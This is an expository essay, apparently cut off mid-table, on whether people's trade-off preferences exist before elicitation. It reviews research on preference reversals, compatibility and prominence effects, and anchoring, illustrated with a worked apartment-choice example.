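# Do people's trade-off preferences exist before they see the available options?

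## What it means for a trade-off preference to exist beforehand

A trade-off preference is a person's view of how much of one good is worth giving up to get more of another, such as pay for free time or speed for safety. Economic theory usually assumes that people have these preferences before anyone asks. Since about 1970, psychologists have collected evidence that people form many of them while answering, and that the wording of a question or the set of options can change the answer. Environmental surveys, medical consultations and the training of language models all rely on such answers.

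Suppose Ines has taken a job in a new city and needs an apartment. She cares about the rent and the length of her commute. Her *trade-off rate* is the extra monthly rent she would pay to shorten her commute by one minute. An agent sends her five apartments, and these five are her *menu*.

| Apartment | Rent per month | Trip to work | Score at €5 a minute | Score at €10 a minute | Score at €20 a minute |
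|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | €1,300 | 15 min | 1,375 | 1,450 | 1,600 |
| Park | €1,200 | 30 min | 1,350 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Canal | €1,000 | 35 min | 1,175 | 1,350 | 1,700 |
| Highway | €1,100 | 40 min | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Suburb | €850 | 60 min | 1,150 | 1,450 | 2,050 |

The canal apartment rules out the highway apartment because it is both cheaper and closer. The other four make up the *Pareto front*, meaning that for each of them, any cheaper apartment on the list is farther away and any closer one is more expensive.

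To choose among the four apartments, Ines needs a rate *w*, the number of euros a minute is worth to her. A *weighted sum* uses this rate to turn rent and minutes into a single score, rent + *w* × minutes (engineers call this step scalarization), and the apartment with the lowest score is best. The canal apartment costs €150 more than the suburban one and saves 25 minutes, so it is better if a minute is worth more than €6. Downtown costs a further €300 and saves another 20 minutes, so it is best above €15. No rate gives the park apartment the lowest score, although it is on the front. Ines could still sensibly want it if her rate isn't constant, for example if she would pay a lot to get the trip down to half an hour and very little to shorten it further.

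*Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a preference out of someone. The agent could ask Ines to choose an apartment, rate each one out of ten, name the most she would pay for the canal apartment, or fill in the downtown rent that would make the two equally good (a method called matching). If she chooses the canal apartment, the agent learns little more than that a rate between €6 and €15 would account for her choice. The agent can't tell from the choice whether she had a rate in mind beforehand. She may have had €10 in mind for weeks, which would be a *stored preference*, one she already holds and only has to report. Or she may have arrived at a reason for the canal apartment while reading the list, which would make it a *constructed preference*, one she works out while answering, from what the question and the options bring to mind.

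### The settled rate in economics, and Slovic's objection

Economists inherited the idea of a settled rate from utility theory. The psychologist Paul Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that the first formal theories of choice grew out of Jeremy Bentham's and James Mill's idea that people maximize utility. Those theories assumed a decision maker with full information, infinite sensitivity to differences and a ranking of all the options. Economists then mostly did not ask people what they wanted. They made preference the basic term of their account of behavior and inferred it from observed choices, according to the description of *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume from a symposium that the economist Daniel McFadden organized at Berkeley. This inference requires stable preferences, because what Ines picks on Monday is a guide to what she will pick on Tuesday only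 if the same ranking produces both choices. Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* lists stability, continuity and precision among the assumptions of the standard mathematics. For Ines, this would mean a smooth curve that pairs every length of trip with an exact rent, with her equally content at every point on it.

Researchers who did ask people about their preferences made a similar assumption. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980), called it "an article of faith" in their field that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out without distorting them. The formal version is *procedure invariance*, the requirement that equivalent ways of eliciting preferences give the same ranking. Slovic compares this to finding the heavier of two objects, where a pan balance gives the same order as weighing each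 object separately on a sliding scale. Choosing resembles using the pan balance, while pricing and matching resemble using the sliding scale. With preferences, however, the two kinds of method often produce different rankings. In the best-known experiments, many people chose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other.

Slovic opened the review with a story that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had told in 1990 about three baseball umpires, who rule whether each pitch is a ball or a strike. The first says "I call them as I see them." On this view, people's values exist, like body temperature, and people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second says "I call them as they are." On this view, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "They ain't nothing till I call them", and Tversky and Thaler thought this umpire best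 fitted the research on preference reversals. Slovic similarly concluded that in many decisions people have no "master list" to consult, and they build the preference on the spot. They may start from a number and adjust it, lean on the attribute that seems most important, or bring in a new consideration that favors one option. Ines might notice that the canal apartment has a balcony and stop worrying about the minutes.

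The claim is narrower than the umpire's line. Slovic wrote that people "often" construct preferences, and had in mind options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environmental policies. His claim doesn't imply that people construct a preference for tea over coffee each morning. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, went further, suggesting that because people have many incommensurable goals, perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized."

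If different ways of asking give different trade-off rates, the answers can't all be accurate reports of an existing rate, so the umpire who calls them as they are must be wrong. The umpire who calls them as he sees them can still say that Ines has a rate and that asking her for a price distorts her report of it, as a cold drink distorts a reading of body temperature. A doctor can check that reading by taking the temperature another way. But to call Ines's price biased, someone has to say which of her other answers shows her true rate, and Slovic points out that we can't automatically assume her choices do.

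### Settled but not stored

An answer can be settled before anyone works it out, even if it isn't stored in memory. Almost nobody has memorized 47 × 38, so a person who needs the answer has to calculate it, but the factors and the rules of arithmetic already determine that it is 1,786.

The same could be true of rent. Suppose Ines would always pay €15 to save an hour. With 20 working days and two trips a day, a trip one minute shorter saves her 40 minutes a month, which is worth €10 to her. That commitment fixes how much extra rent she would pay for each minute cut from the trip, even though she has never computed the rate.

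A person can check 47 × 38 by subtracting 47 × 2 from 47 × 40, which also gives 1,786. Someone who gets a different answer will usually find the mistake. If Ines's rate is settled in the same way, then choosing, pricing and matching are different ways to reach €10, and she should get that answer from each unless she makes a mistake. Agreement between the methods is therefore evidence that her rate was settled, but not that she had stored it.

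The word "constructed" tends to confuse this question because it has two meanings, which Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) separate in *Values and preferences*. In the first, a preference is constructed if it changes with context. They argue that all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context affects nearly every part of judging and choosing. In the second, a preference is constructed if the person calculates it during the choice. They argue that many preferences are, and that the useful question is how much calculation is involved, which depends on the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

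Computing a preference on the spot and having it vary with context can each occur without the other. Ines calculates her €10, but the result stays the same as long as the rate of €15 an hour does. Her taste for hot drinks in January and cold ones in July varies with context but takes no calculation. So evidence that a preference shifts with context doesn't show that people computed it on the spot, and evidence that they computed it doesn't show that the result could have been different. A rate that exists beforehand is hard to reconcile with an answer that people work out during the question and that depends on features of the question they would themselves consider irrelevant.

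### Three hypotheses and their predictions

Ines might have a stored rate of, say, €10, or her other commitments might determine that rate just as two factors determine their product. The two cases are equivalent for testing.

Ines might instead hold only a range beforehand, say €8 to €14, with her answer within it depending on the occasion. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, describes people as building specific preferences out of more basic values, which could easily leave a range of possible answers. Research on memory offers a mechanism. Koriat (2013) distinguishes the whole population of considerations in a person's memory, which is stable, from those the person can reach when asked, which vary. Ines knows about the freezing platform, the podcasts she likes on the train and the state of her savings, but she won't think of all three every time. Weber and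 Johnson add that order matters. People who have to pick an option look first for its merits, people who have to reject one look first for its faults, and whatever comes to mind first interferes with recalling the rest. On their account, people neither build preferences from nothing on each occasion nor hold them unchanged.

Another possibility is that no trade-off preference exists until the question is asked, though Ines surely has feelings about crowded trains and high rents before she sees any list. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people bring attitudes to questions about public issues, likes or dislikes of some strength, and that an amount of money is just one more way to express them. They write a response as *X* = *A* + *S* + *e*, where *A* is the feeling common to all ways of asking, *S* is specific to the kind of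 response, and *e* is error. A large *A* can make different measures rank a set of issues in much the same order, but it doesn't supply an exchange rate. Ines can detest commuting, reliably and by every measure, without having a value in euros for a minute of it.

The three hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when someone changes how the question is asked, which options are offered, or the day of asking. In the table, a choice between two apartments is a close call if their break-even rate falls inside Ines's range, and lopsided if it falls well outside.

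| What Ines holds beforehand | A different elicitation method | A different menu | A different date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate (€10) | Same ranking, apart from random slips | Adding or removing an apartment leaves her ranking of the others alone | Same answer, unless her tastes or circumstances have changed |
| A range (€8 to €14) | Answers move, but stay between €8 and €14 | A new apartment can tip a close call, not a lopsided one | Answers drift within the range, and the range stays put |
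| Nothing relevant | Answers follow what the method brings to mind, with no common bounds | A new apartment, or a stray number on the page, can overturn even a lopsided ranking | The same question may bring the same answer; a reworded one need not |

These predictions assume that the change provides no new information. If Ines learns something about local rents from a new listing, she may revise her ranking for good reason under any of the three.

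A person with a range of acceptable rates can appear to have an exact one. If Ines's range is €8 to €14, she takes the canal apartment from the agent's list every time, because it is the better choice at any rate between €6 and €15. But if the alternative costs €1,220 and is 15 minutes from work, the break-even rate is €11, which is inside her range, so her answer may depend on the method or on her mood. Consistent answers to easy questions are therefore weak evidence that she has an exact rate, and wavering on a close choice is weak evidence that she has no preference at all.

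Some experimenters have tried to measure the range directly. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, had people compare a lottery with a rising series of guaranteed amounts and let them answer "I'm not sure about my preference." In a hypothetical example, the lottery pays £35 with a 60% chance and £17 otherwise, and the respondent is unsure whether to prefer it to guaranteed amounts from £23.50 to £26.50. The real participants' unsure intervals did not systematically shrink or grow with repetition, and wider intervals went with more variable valuations, as one would expect if the intervals are real. However, participants had no financial reason to report their intervals accurately.

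Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, avoided that problem by letting people randomize between two options at odds they set themselves, with real payments. When the options were a sure sum and an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing, participants on average chose to randomize for every sure sum between 5.30 and 11.90 dollars. About three-quarters of them randomized over a range of values in at least two of three such questions, and 21% never did. If people randomized because they couldn't rank the options, they were unable to rank them over a wide range, with the top more than double the bottom. But Agranov and Ortoleva note that a person with a complete ranking can prefer a mixture to either of its parts, and that some people may randomize to avoid regret.

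It is also unclear how much a range can explain. Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon* (2007), proposed that imprecision explains why people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Cubitt and colleagues looked at other departures from the standard theory of choice under risk and found little sign that people with less precise preferences were more prone to them, so those departures seem to need an explanation besides imprecision.

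Timing is the hardest test to interpret. Simon and colleagues (2008) measured people's preferences before, during and after a decision. The preferences shifted to support the option that was winning, then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They take this to mean that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the return also suggests that people began with a range of preferences rather than none, although the starting point was itself a set of answers to questions.

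Asking people about a preference can also affect what they later do or say. Weber and Johnson cite research by Vicki Morwitz and collaborators in which a single question about whether people intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. If Ines gives the same figure in March as in January, she may be repeating what she settled on in January, when the agent first made her think about it. Changing the method or the menu between the two dates partly solves this problem, because remembering her answer to one question doesn't automatically give her the answer to another.

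## Preference reversals between choosing, pricing and matching

Researchers can keep the options the same but change the method by asking people to choose between two things and later asking what each is worth. Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein did this with gambles, which suit the purpose because a few numbers describe them completely. Each gamble trades off the chance of winning against the size of the prize. In 1968 the two had noticed that people's choices depended mostly on the odds, while the prices they named depended mostly on the dollar amounts. If so, it should be possible to design pairs of bets where people would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

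Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value is the average result over many plays. For the long shot it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2, or $3.94.

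In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each. The money was imaginary. They chose the safer bet about half the time, and 127 of them (73%) put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The choices they later contradicted averaged 3.1 on a scale of preference strength from 1 to 4, about the same as the ones they stuck to, so they weren't indifferent when they chose.

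Suppose a student chooses the safer bet over the long shot but sets a selling price of $3.90 for the safer bet and $6 for the long shot. A selling price is supposed to be the amount of money the student finds as good as the bet. If so, the student should prefer the long shot, which has the higher price. The student chose the safer bet, so the answers violate procedure invariance.

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 students who played the bets for real money. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, with a reminder of the earlier answers before the last round. The experimenter spun a roulette wheel to generate an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise played it. This gave students a reason to name honest prices, because asking too much meant missing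 offers worth taking and asking too little risked selling for less than the bet was worth. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they had chosen a safer bet, and five more did so some of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the game to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for ten weeks. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; published in a journal in 1973) reports that 44 people finished 53 games with their own money. The table gives the rates of reversal in both directions for bets with a positive expected value.

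| Participants | Money | Of those choosing the safer bet, share pricing the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, share pricing the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices | Real | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, selling prices | Real | 81% | 10% |

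The stakes in the casino were mostly low. Players could set the value of a chip anywhere from 5 cents to $5, and in 32 of the 53 games they chose 5 cents, which made the largest prize $4.85. The more informative part of the study is a set of bets with the wins and losses swapped, so that players expected to lose and had to say what they would pay to avoid playing. If people had overpriced the long shots because they wanted to keep them for the excitement of playing, the effect should have disappeared or reversed with these bets. Instead, in 76% of the cases where players chose to play the long shot, they then offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safer bet.

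### Errors, incentives and markets

Preferences that vary randomly within a range can't explain these reversals unless the method of asking also shifts answers in one direction. Suppose that on any given occasion a student favors the safer bet with probability *p*, whichever method the experimenter uses. The chance of favoring the safer bet when choosing and the long shot when pricing is then *p*(1 − *p*). The opposite combination is equally likely, and neither probability can exceed 25%. In the first experiment, however, 42.5% of all pairs of answers were reversals of the first kind and 3.1% were of the second.

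Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a less restrictive version, in which each person has a true preference but misreports it at different rates when choosing and when pricing. Different error rates can make one kind of reversal more common than the other. But when they solved for *p*, the share of true preferences for the safer bet, the three experiments gave values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 for *p*(1 − *p*). These values are impossible because *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25.

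Individual answers don't look like slips either. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points all three times, but priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550.

Errors that raise the price of one bet more than the other are harder to rule out. Nobody will ask much more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4, whereas someone pricing carelessly could ask as much as $16 for the long shot. But an error that reliably raises the price of one kind of bet is a bias in the pricing method, so choosing and pricing don't measure the same thing equally well.

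In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran a series of experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." Slovic recounts that they worked from a list of 13 objections, including the possibility that participants had behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott used special incentives, controlled for task order and income effects, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether sellers were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions. The preference reversals persisted. Other economists then raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of the participant. Robert Reilly put out the cash in 1982 and still found a substantial number of reversals, though somewhat fewer than Grether and Plott had. Reversals also survived in an experimental market where people could trade their bets.

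The reversals eventually disappeared in two sets of experiments, by Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994. According to Slovic, these used market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The usual penalty in this literature is a money pump. The experimenter sells the student the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safer bet, which the student says is better, and buys that back for $3.90. The student has then lost $2.10 and holds neither bet, and the cycle can be repeated.

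I don't think this is evidence for a settled rate, because all three hypotheses about what people hold beforehand predict it. Someone with a hidden ranking would learn to report it accurately, and someone with no ranking would learn to make one up and stick to it, because both lose money until they do. It would help to know whether the same people, trained in different markets, end up with the same ranking. The interviews after the 1971 experiment suggest that people vary in how much they care about consistency. Of 11 students who had reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after the experimenter explained the money pump. Two refused to change either answer and maintained that both reflected how they felt.

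### Why long shots get high prices

A reversal could occur because the person's choices are circular or because their prices don't match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished these explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of cash that lay between the two prices. The student who chose the safer bet but priced it at $3.90 and the other at $6, for example, would also choose between $5 and each bet. Slovic gives most of the resulting percentages, and Slovic, Griffin and Tversky give the figure for underpricing in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*.

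| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the safer bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the long shot | Takes $5 | Choices run in a circle | 10% |
| Takes $5 | Takes $5 | Price of the long shot is too high | Nearly two-thirds |
| Takes the long shot | Takes the safer bet | Price of the safer bet is too low | Under 10% |
| Takes $5 | Takes the safer bet | Both prices are off | The rest |

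People mostly choose in a consistent order but price the long shot too high, since they would take that amount in cash over the bet. The price is too high only relative to their own choices, which aren't necessarily their true preferences.

The first explanation was that people anchor on the prize when asked for a price. They start from the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjust it downward too little. One student in the 1971 experiment defended a price by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter replied that the chance of winning was far below a half, the student admitted looking at the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

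Slovic, Griffin and Tversky proposed a more general idea, *compatibility*, which holds that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. They tested it first on predictions, which can be right or wrong. Students saw the market value of 12 companies in dollars and their profits as a rank, and predicted the next year's market value either in dollars or as a rank. The dollar figure carried 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and 32% in the rank predictions. An answer scale can therefore shift the weights even when no preferences are involved.

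For bets, they wrote the value of a chance *P* of winning *X* dollars as *P* × *X*ᵃ. The exponent *a* works as a trade-off rate: it is roughly the percentage of the winning chance a person would give up for a prize 1% larger. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman estimated it separately from choices and from prices, it was higher in pricing for 87% of 179 people. To see what this does, take exponents of 0.8 for choosing and 1.2 for pricing (made-up values), and two bets from the experiments:

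| Bet | Cash equivalent at 0.8 (choosing) | Cash equivalent at 1.2 (pricing) |
|---|---|---|
| 35/36 chance of $4 | $3.86 | $3.91 |
| 11/36 chance of $16 | $3.63 | $5.96 |

Changing the exponent barely affects the near-certain bet but adds more than $2 to the long shot, which is enough to reverse their order.

If reversals occur because prices and prizes are both in money, non-cash prizes should produce fewer of them, and they did. Reversals made up 41% of answers with cash prizes and 24% with prizes such as movie passes and trips to Hawaii. People chose the safer bet about equally often in both cases, so the difference came from how they priced the bets. Eye-tracking experiments have since found that people's attention also shifts between probabilities and amounts depending on the task.

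Reversals also occur without gambling. When Slovic and colleagues offered pairs such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, people chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but gave it the higher cash price only 25% of the time. These payments carried no risk, which is a problem for economists who had tried to explain reversals by giving up one of the axioms about risk. The reversals probably weren't mostly due to people pricing the payments one at a time but choosing between them in pairs. When another group rated the attractiveness of each payment, also one at a time, only 11% of the answers were reversals, compared with 52% for pricing.

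### Lives against money

Preference reversals may be easy to produce with gambles, because few people have had reason to decide how much of a 33% chance they would give up for a larger prize. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic used a trade-off that governments have to make. Respondents considered two road-safety programs for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year.

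| Program | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

Program X saves 70 more lives than the alternative and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life. Anyone who values a life at more than that should choose X. When respondents chose directly, 67% picked X.

Other groups did a matching task, in which they filled in a number missing from the same table. Suppose the cost of X is missing and someone writes $40 million. That person thinks 70 lives are worth an extra $28 million, or $400,000 each, so they should prefer Y when X costs its actual $55 million. Only 4% of the matching answers favored X.

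Different people did the two tasks, so no individual was observed giving inconsistent answers. But if the groups were alike, at least 63% of people would choose X and also give a matching answer that favors Y. They would value a life at more than $614,000 when choosing and at less than that when matching. They could not be accurately reporting a single fixed value both times, but they could have a range of acceptable values. Someone who finds any value from $300,000 to $1 million defensible could give both answers, using the higher or lower end of the range depending on the method.

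Compatibility alone doesn't explain this result, because some groups filled in a number of deaths rather than a cost. Tversky and colleagues proposed a second effect, *prominence*, in which the more important attribute gets more weight in choosing than in matching. The idea goes back to experiments in which Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until they were equally good, and later choose between them. People tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as the baseball player with the higher batting average over the one with more home runs, rather than picking at random between options they had made equal. People can justify a choice by saying "It saves more lives" without working out an exchange rate, and that reason is easy to defend to others. Matching requires a number, so they can't rely on that reason alone.

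Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that judgments of how strongly people preferred an option resembled choices, while judgments of its value in money resembled matching. Ratings, which AI developers also collect on language models' answers, fell in between. They concluded that only qualitative tasks favor the prominent attribute. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) instead explains the difference by whether the task is to tell the options apart or to make them equal.

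Slovic, Griffin and Tversky also tested both effects in one experiment, in which 200 students evaluated pairs of bets by several methods. The figures are the percentages of answers that favored the safer bet.

| Method | Small prizes | Prizes 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 71% | 80% |
| Filling in a missing probability | 72% | 74% |
| Filling in a missing prize | 50% | 48% |
| Pricing each bet | 29% | 56% |

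People give the odds more weight when they fill in a probability and the money more weight when they fill in a prize, as compatibility predicts. Choosing involves neither unit, so the weights in choice should have fallen between those in the other two tasks, but they didn't. To explain this, Slovic and colleagues suggested that people consider the odds more important than the money, and that prominence therefore gives the odds extra weight in choice. They acknowledged that they had seen no reason to assume this before they had the data, although ratings of bets also depend mainly on the odds.

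If they are right, the close agreement between choosing and filling in a probability is a coincidence, produced by two different biases of about the same size. Agreement between methods would then be weaker evidence that Ines had settled on a rate before she saw the apartments. Her choices and her matching answers could both give €10 a minute because the two methods are biased in the same direction. A better check would pair methods that should be biased in opposite directions, such as having her fill in a missing rent for one pair of apartments and a missing travel time for another.

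## Arbitrary numbers and the prices people then name

The price people name can change if they see a different number beforehand, even when the method of asking stays the same. Psychologists call such a number or starting point an *anchor*. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result, and then asked for their best guess. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher guesses, although everyone could see that the numbers were picked by chance. Other anchors include the first solution that optimization software displays and the rating that a recommender system predicts.

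Few people know how many African countries belong to the United Nations, so it isn't surprising that their guesses rely on whatever number they are given. They should have a better idea of what a box of chocolates is worth to them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether they do.

### Social security digits

In the first experiment, 55 students in an MBA class at MIT saw six products with an average retail price of about $70, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students turned the last two digits of their US social security number into a dollar price. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. A random device determined which of the two answers would count. If it was the second, a randomly drawn price determined whether the sale went through, much as the roulette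 wheel did in Lichtenstein and Slovic's game, so students had an incentive to answer honestly.

Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the cheaper of two wines, the averages were $28 and $9. Across the six products, the correlation between digits and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Yet nearly all the students put a higher price on the better wine than on the cheaper one, and on the keyboard than on a trackball.

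Ariely and colleagues explain this with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. Because $25 is within her range for the ordinary wine, she could say either yes or no to buying it at that price, and she says yes. She then treats that answer as a precedent, so the ordinary wine must be worth at least $25 and the better one more than that.

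### Payments for an unpleasant sound

The students may have taken the digits as a hint about shop prices they didn't know. Ariely and colleagues therefore switched to a high-pitched scream played over headphones, which had no market price and which people could sample first. They played it for 30 seconds to 132 people at MIT, mostly students. They then asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked a second group the same question with 50 cents, and showed a third group no price. Next, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and did this three times. Each time, a computer drew an offer between 5 cents and $1, and anyone whose price was below the offer heard the sound and was paid the amount offered.

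The people who had seen 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had seen 10 cents and 44 cents for those who had seen no price. The gap persisted over the nine rounds, although everyone saw the same distribution of offers and kept hearing the sound. Because the 50-cent group asked for more, they turned down more offers and earned $1.53 instead of $2.16.

Within each group, however, prices rose with duration. They averaged 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for 60, and the ratios between them did not differ significantly among the groups. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that an irrelevant number can move the first price, but later prices keep a sensible relation to it.

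The next experiment made the sounds ten times longer and the payments ten times larger. The anchor came from the first three digits of each student's social security number, so 678 became $6.78. Of the 90 students, those with digits below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those with digits above it asked for $5.76. The order of the sounds also affected how much students asked for.

| Order of the sounds | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
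|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

The students who started with 600 seconds of noise asked for only 37% more than those who started with 100 seconds, although the noise lasted six times as long. The first group then lowered its prices for shorter sounds, while the second raised its prices for longer ones. The prices in each row look reasonable on their own, but the two groups' prices for the same 300-second sound differ by $1.91.

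Ariely and colleagues also ran an auction with 53 students in groups of six to eight. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the sound and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents and 59 cents in groups that had first considered $1. Bids converged within groups but not between the two conditions. The markets that eliminated preference reversals had penalized inconsistent choices, but these bidders were already consistent in asking for more money for longer sounds. They could also learn only from others who had seen the same anchor. The high-anchor groups wanted 4.5 times as much for 60 seconds as for 10, and the low-anchor groups 2.8 times as much, so the ratios were less steady than before.

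The most direct test of the idea that the first answer sets a precedent involved 44 students, who heard three different sounds. Half considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and half in the reverse order. For the third sound, the students who had started with 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who had started with 10 and just seen 90 asked for 45. If the latest number mattered most, the second group should have asked for more.

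The anchors seem to have changed the price people named for the sound without changing how bad they thought it was. When students ranked 300 seconds of it among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds, neither their digits nor the order of the sounds significantly affected its rank. The anchors also didn't significantly affect how many people preferred the sound to having a finger squeezed in a vise, although 44 students are too few to rule out a modest effect.

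This might mean that only money is arbitrary. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade compared pricing with experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of tones. In those experiments the numbers vary widely from person to person, but the ratios between them are fairly stable. Ariely and colleagues answer that students know what a dollar buys, whereas nobody knows beforehand what 100 points of loudness are. They also ran a version without money, in which 59 people at Berkeley traded the sound against drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. Both groups would endure more of the sound to avoid a larger drink. The anchor roughly doubled the rate at which people traded one experience for the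 other, even though everyone had just sampled both.

### Orderly answers without a stored rate

Suppose Ines would accept any rate from €8 to €14 in extra rent for each minute cut from her commute. The agent asks how much extra rent she would pay to save 10 minutes, and mentions either €80 or €140 in the question. She gives that figure as her answer and uses it to work out what she would pay for other time savings.

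| Minutes saved | Extra rent if the agent mentions €80 | Extra rent if the agent mentions €140 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €80 | €140 |
| 20 | €160 | €280 |
| 30 | €240 | €420 |

An economist who saw only one column would find Ines's answers consistent. She pays more for more minutes, her rate is constant, and she will never contradict herself as long as she remembers her first answer. The economist would conclude that a minute is worth €8 to her, or €14, depending on what the agent happened to say. More questions of the same sort wouldn't reveal the agent's influence. That would require comparing her answers with those she would have given after a different first question. Since she can't start over without having heard the original question, experimenters compare groups of people who were asked different first questions.

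Demand can be orderly even when people have less in mind than a range. Ariely and colleagues cite a 1962 argument by the economist Gary Becker that shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford will still buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose a shopper has €12 and no preference about coffee, and is equally likely to buy any number of €1 coffees from 0 to 12. They buy six on average. At €2 each, they can buy at most six, and the average falls to three.

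### Paying to hear poetry, or being paid

Ines at least knows that a shorter trip is better. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) examined whether people always know that much in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. The title refers to Mark Twain's novel, in which Tom gets his friends to trade him their belongings for the chance to whitewash a fence.

Ariely told 146 students at Berkeley that he would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. He asked half of them whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if they were paid $2. In the first group 3% said yes, compared with 59% in the second. All of them then learned that the reading was free, and 35% of the first group wanted to hear when and where it was, compared with 8% of the second. In a second experiment, at MIT, students priced readings of one, three and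 six minutes. On average, those first asked about paying offered money and those first asked about being paid requested it, and both groups named larger amounts for longer readings.

Students may infer from a question about payment that the reading is unpleasant. In the third experiment, they therefore heard a minute of the poetry first, and both questions appeared on the same sheet. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit answered the question about being paid, and those whose number ended in an even digit answered the question about paying. The gap remained. Of the students who had considered paying, 49% were willing to attend for free, compared with 9% of those who had considered being paid.

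Even so, most students in both groups would not have gone to the reading for free, and on average both groups wanted to be paid, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other. The question seems to have swayed a large minority who could have gone either way. The size of the digit, which students had to insert as the dollar amount, had no effect on their valuations. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the question affected whether students saw the reading as good or bad, but not how good or bad. This is hard to square with the keyboard result, where the size of the number had seemed to matter a lot.

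### Replications

In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the product experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used computer-generated random numbers instead of social security digits, and replaced some of the goods, partly because many students were too young to buy wine. They also had students name selling prices as well as buying prices, and added a version with lotteries. The table shows average keyboard prices for people whose numbers were in the lowest and highest fifths.

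| Experiment | Participants analyzed | Correlation of number and price, across items | Keyboard, lowest numbers | Keyboard, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 | $16 | $56 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | 79 | −0.11 to 0.21 | $39 | $47 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | 78 | −0.08 to −0.01 | $31 | $28 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling, with less explanation | 79 | 0.00 to 0.20 | $40 | $42 |
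| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling lotteries | 108 | −0.08 to 0.08 | | |

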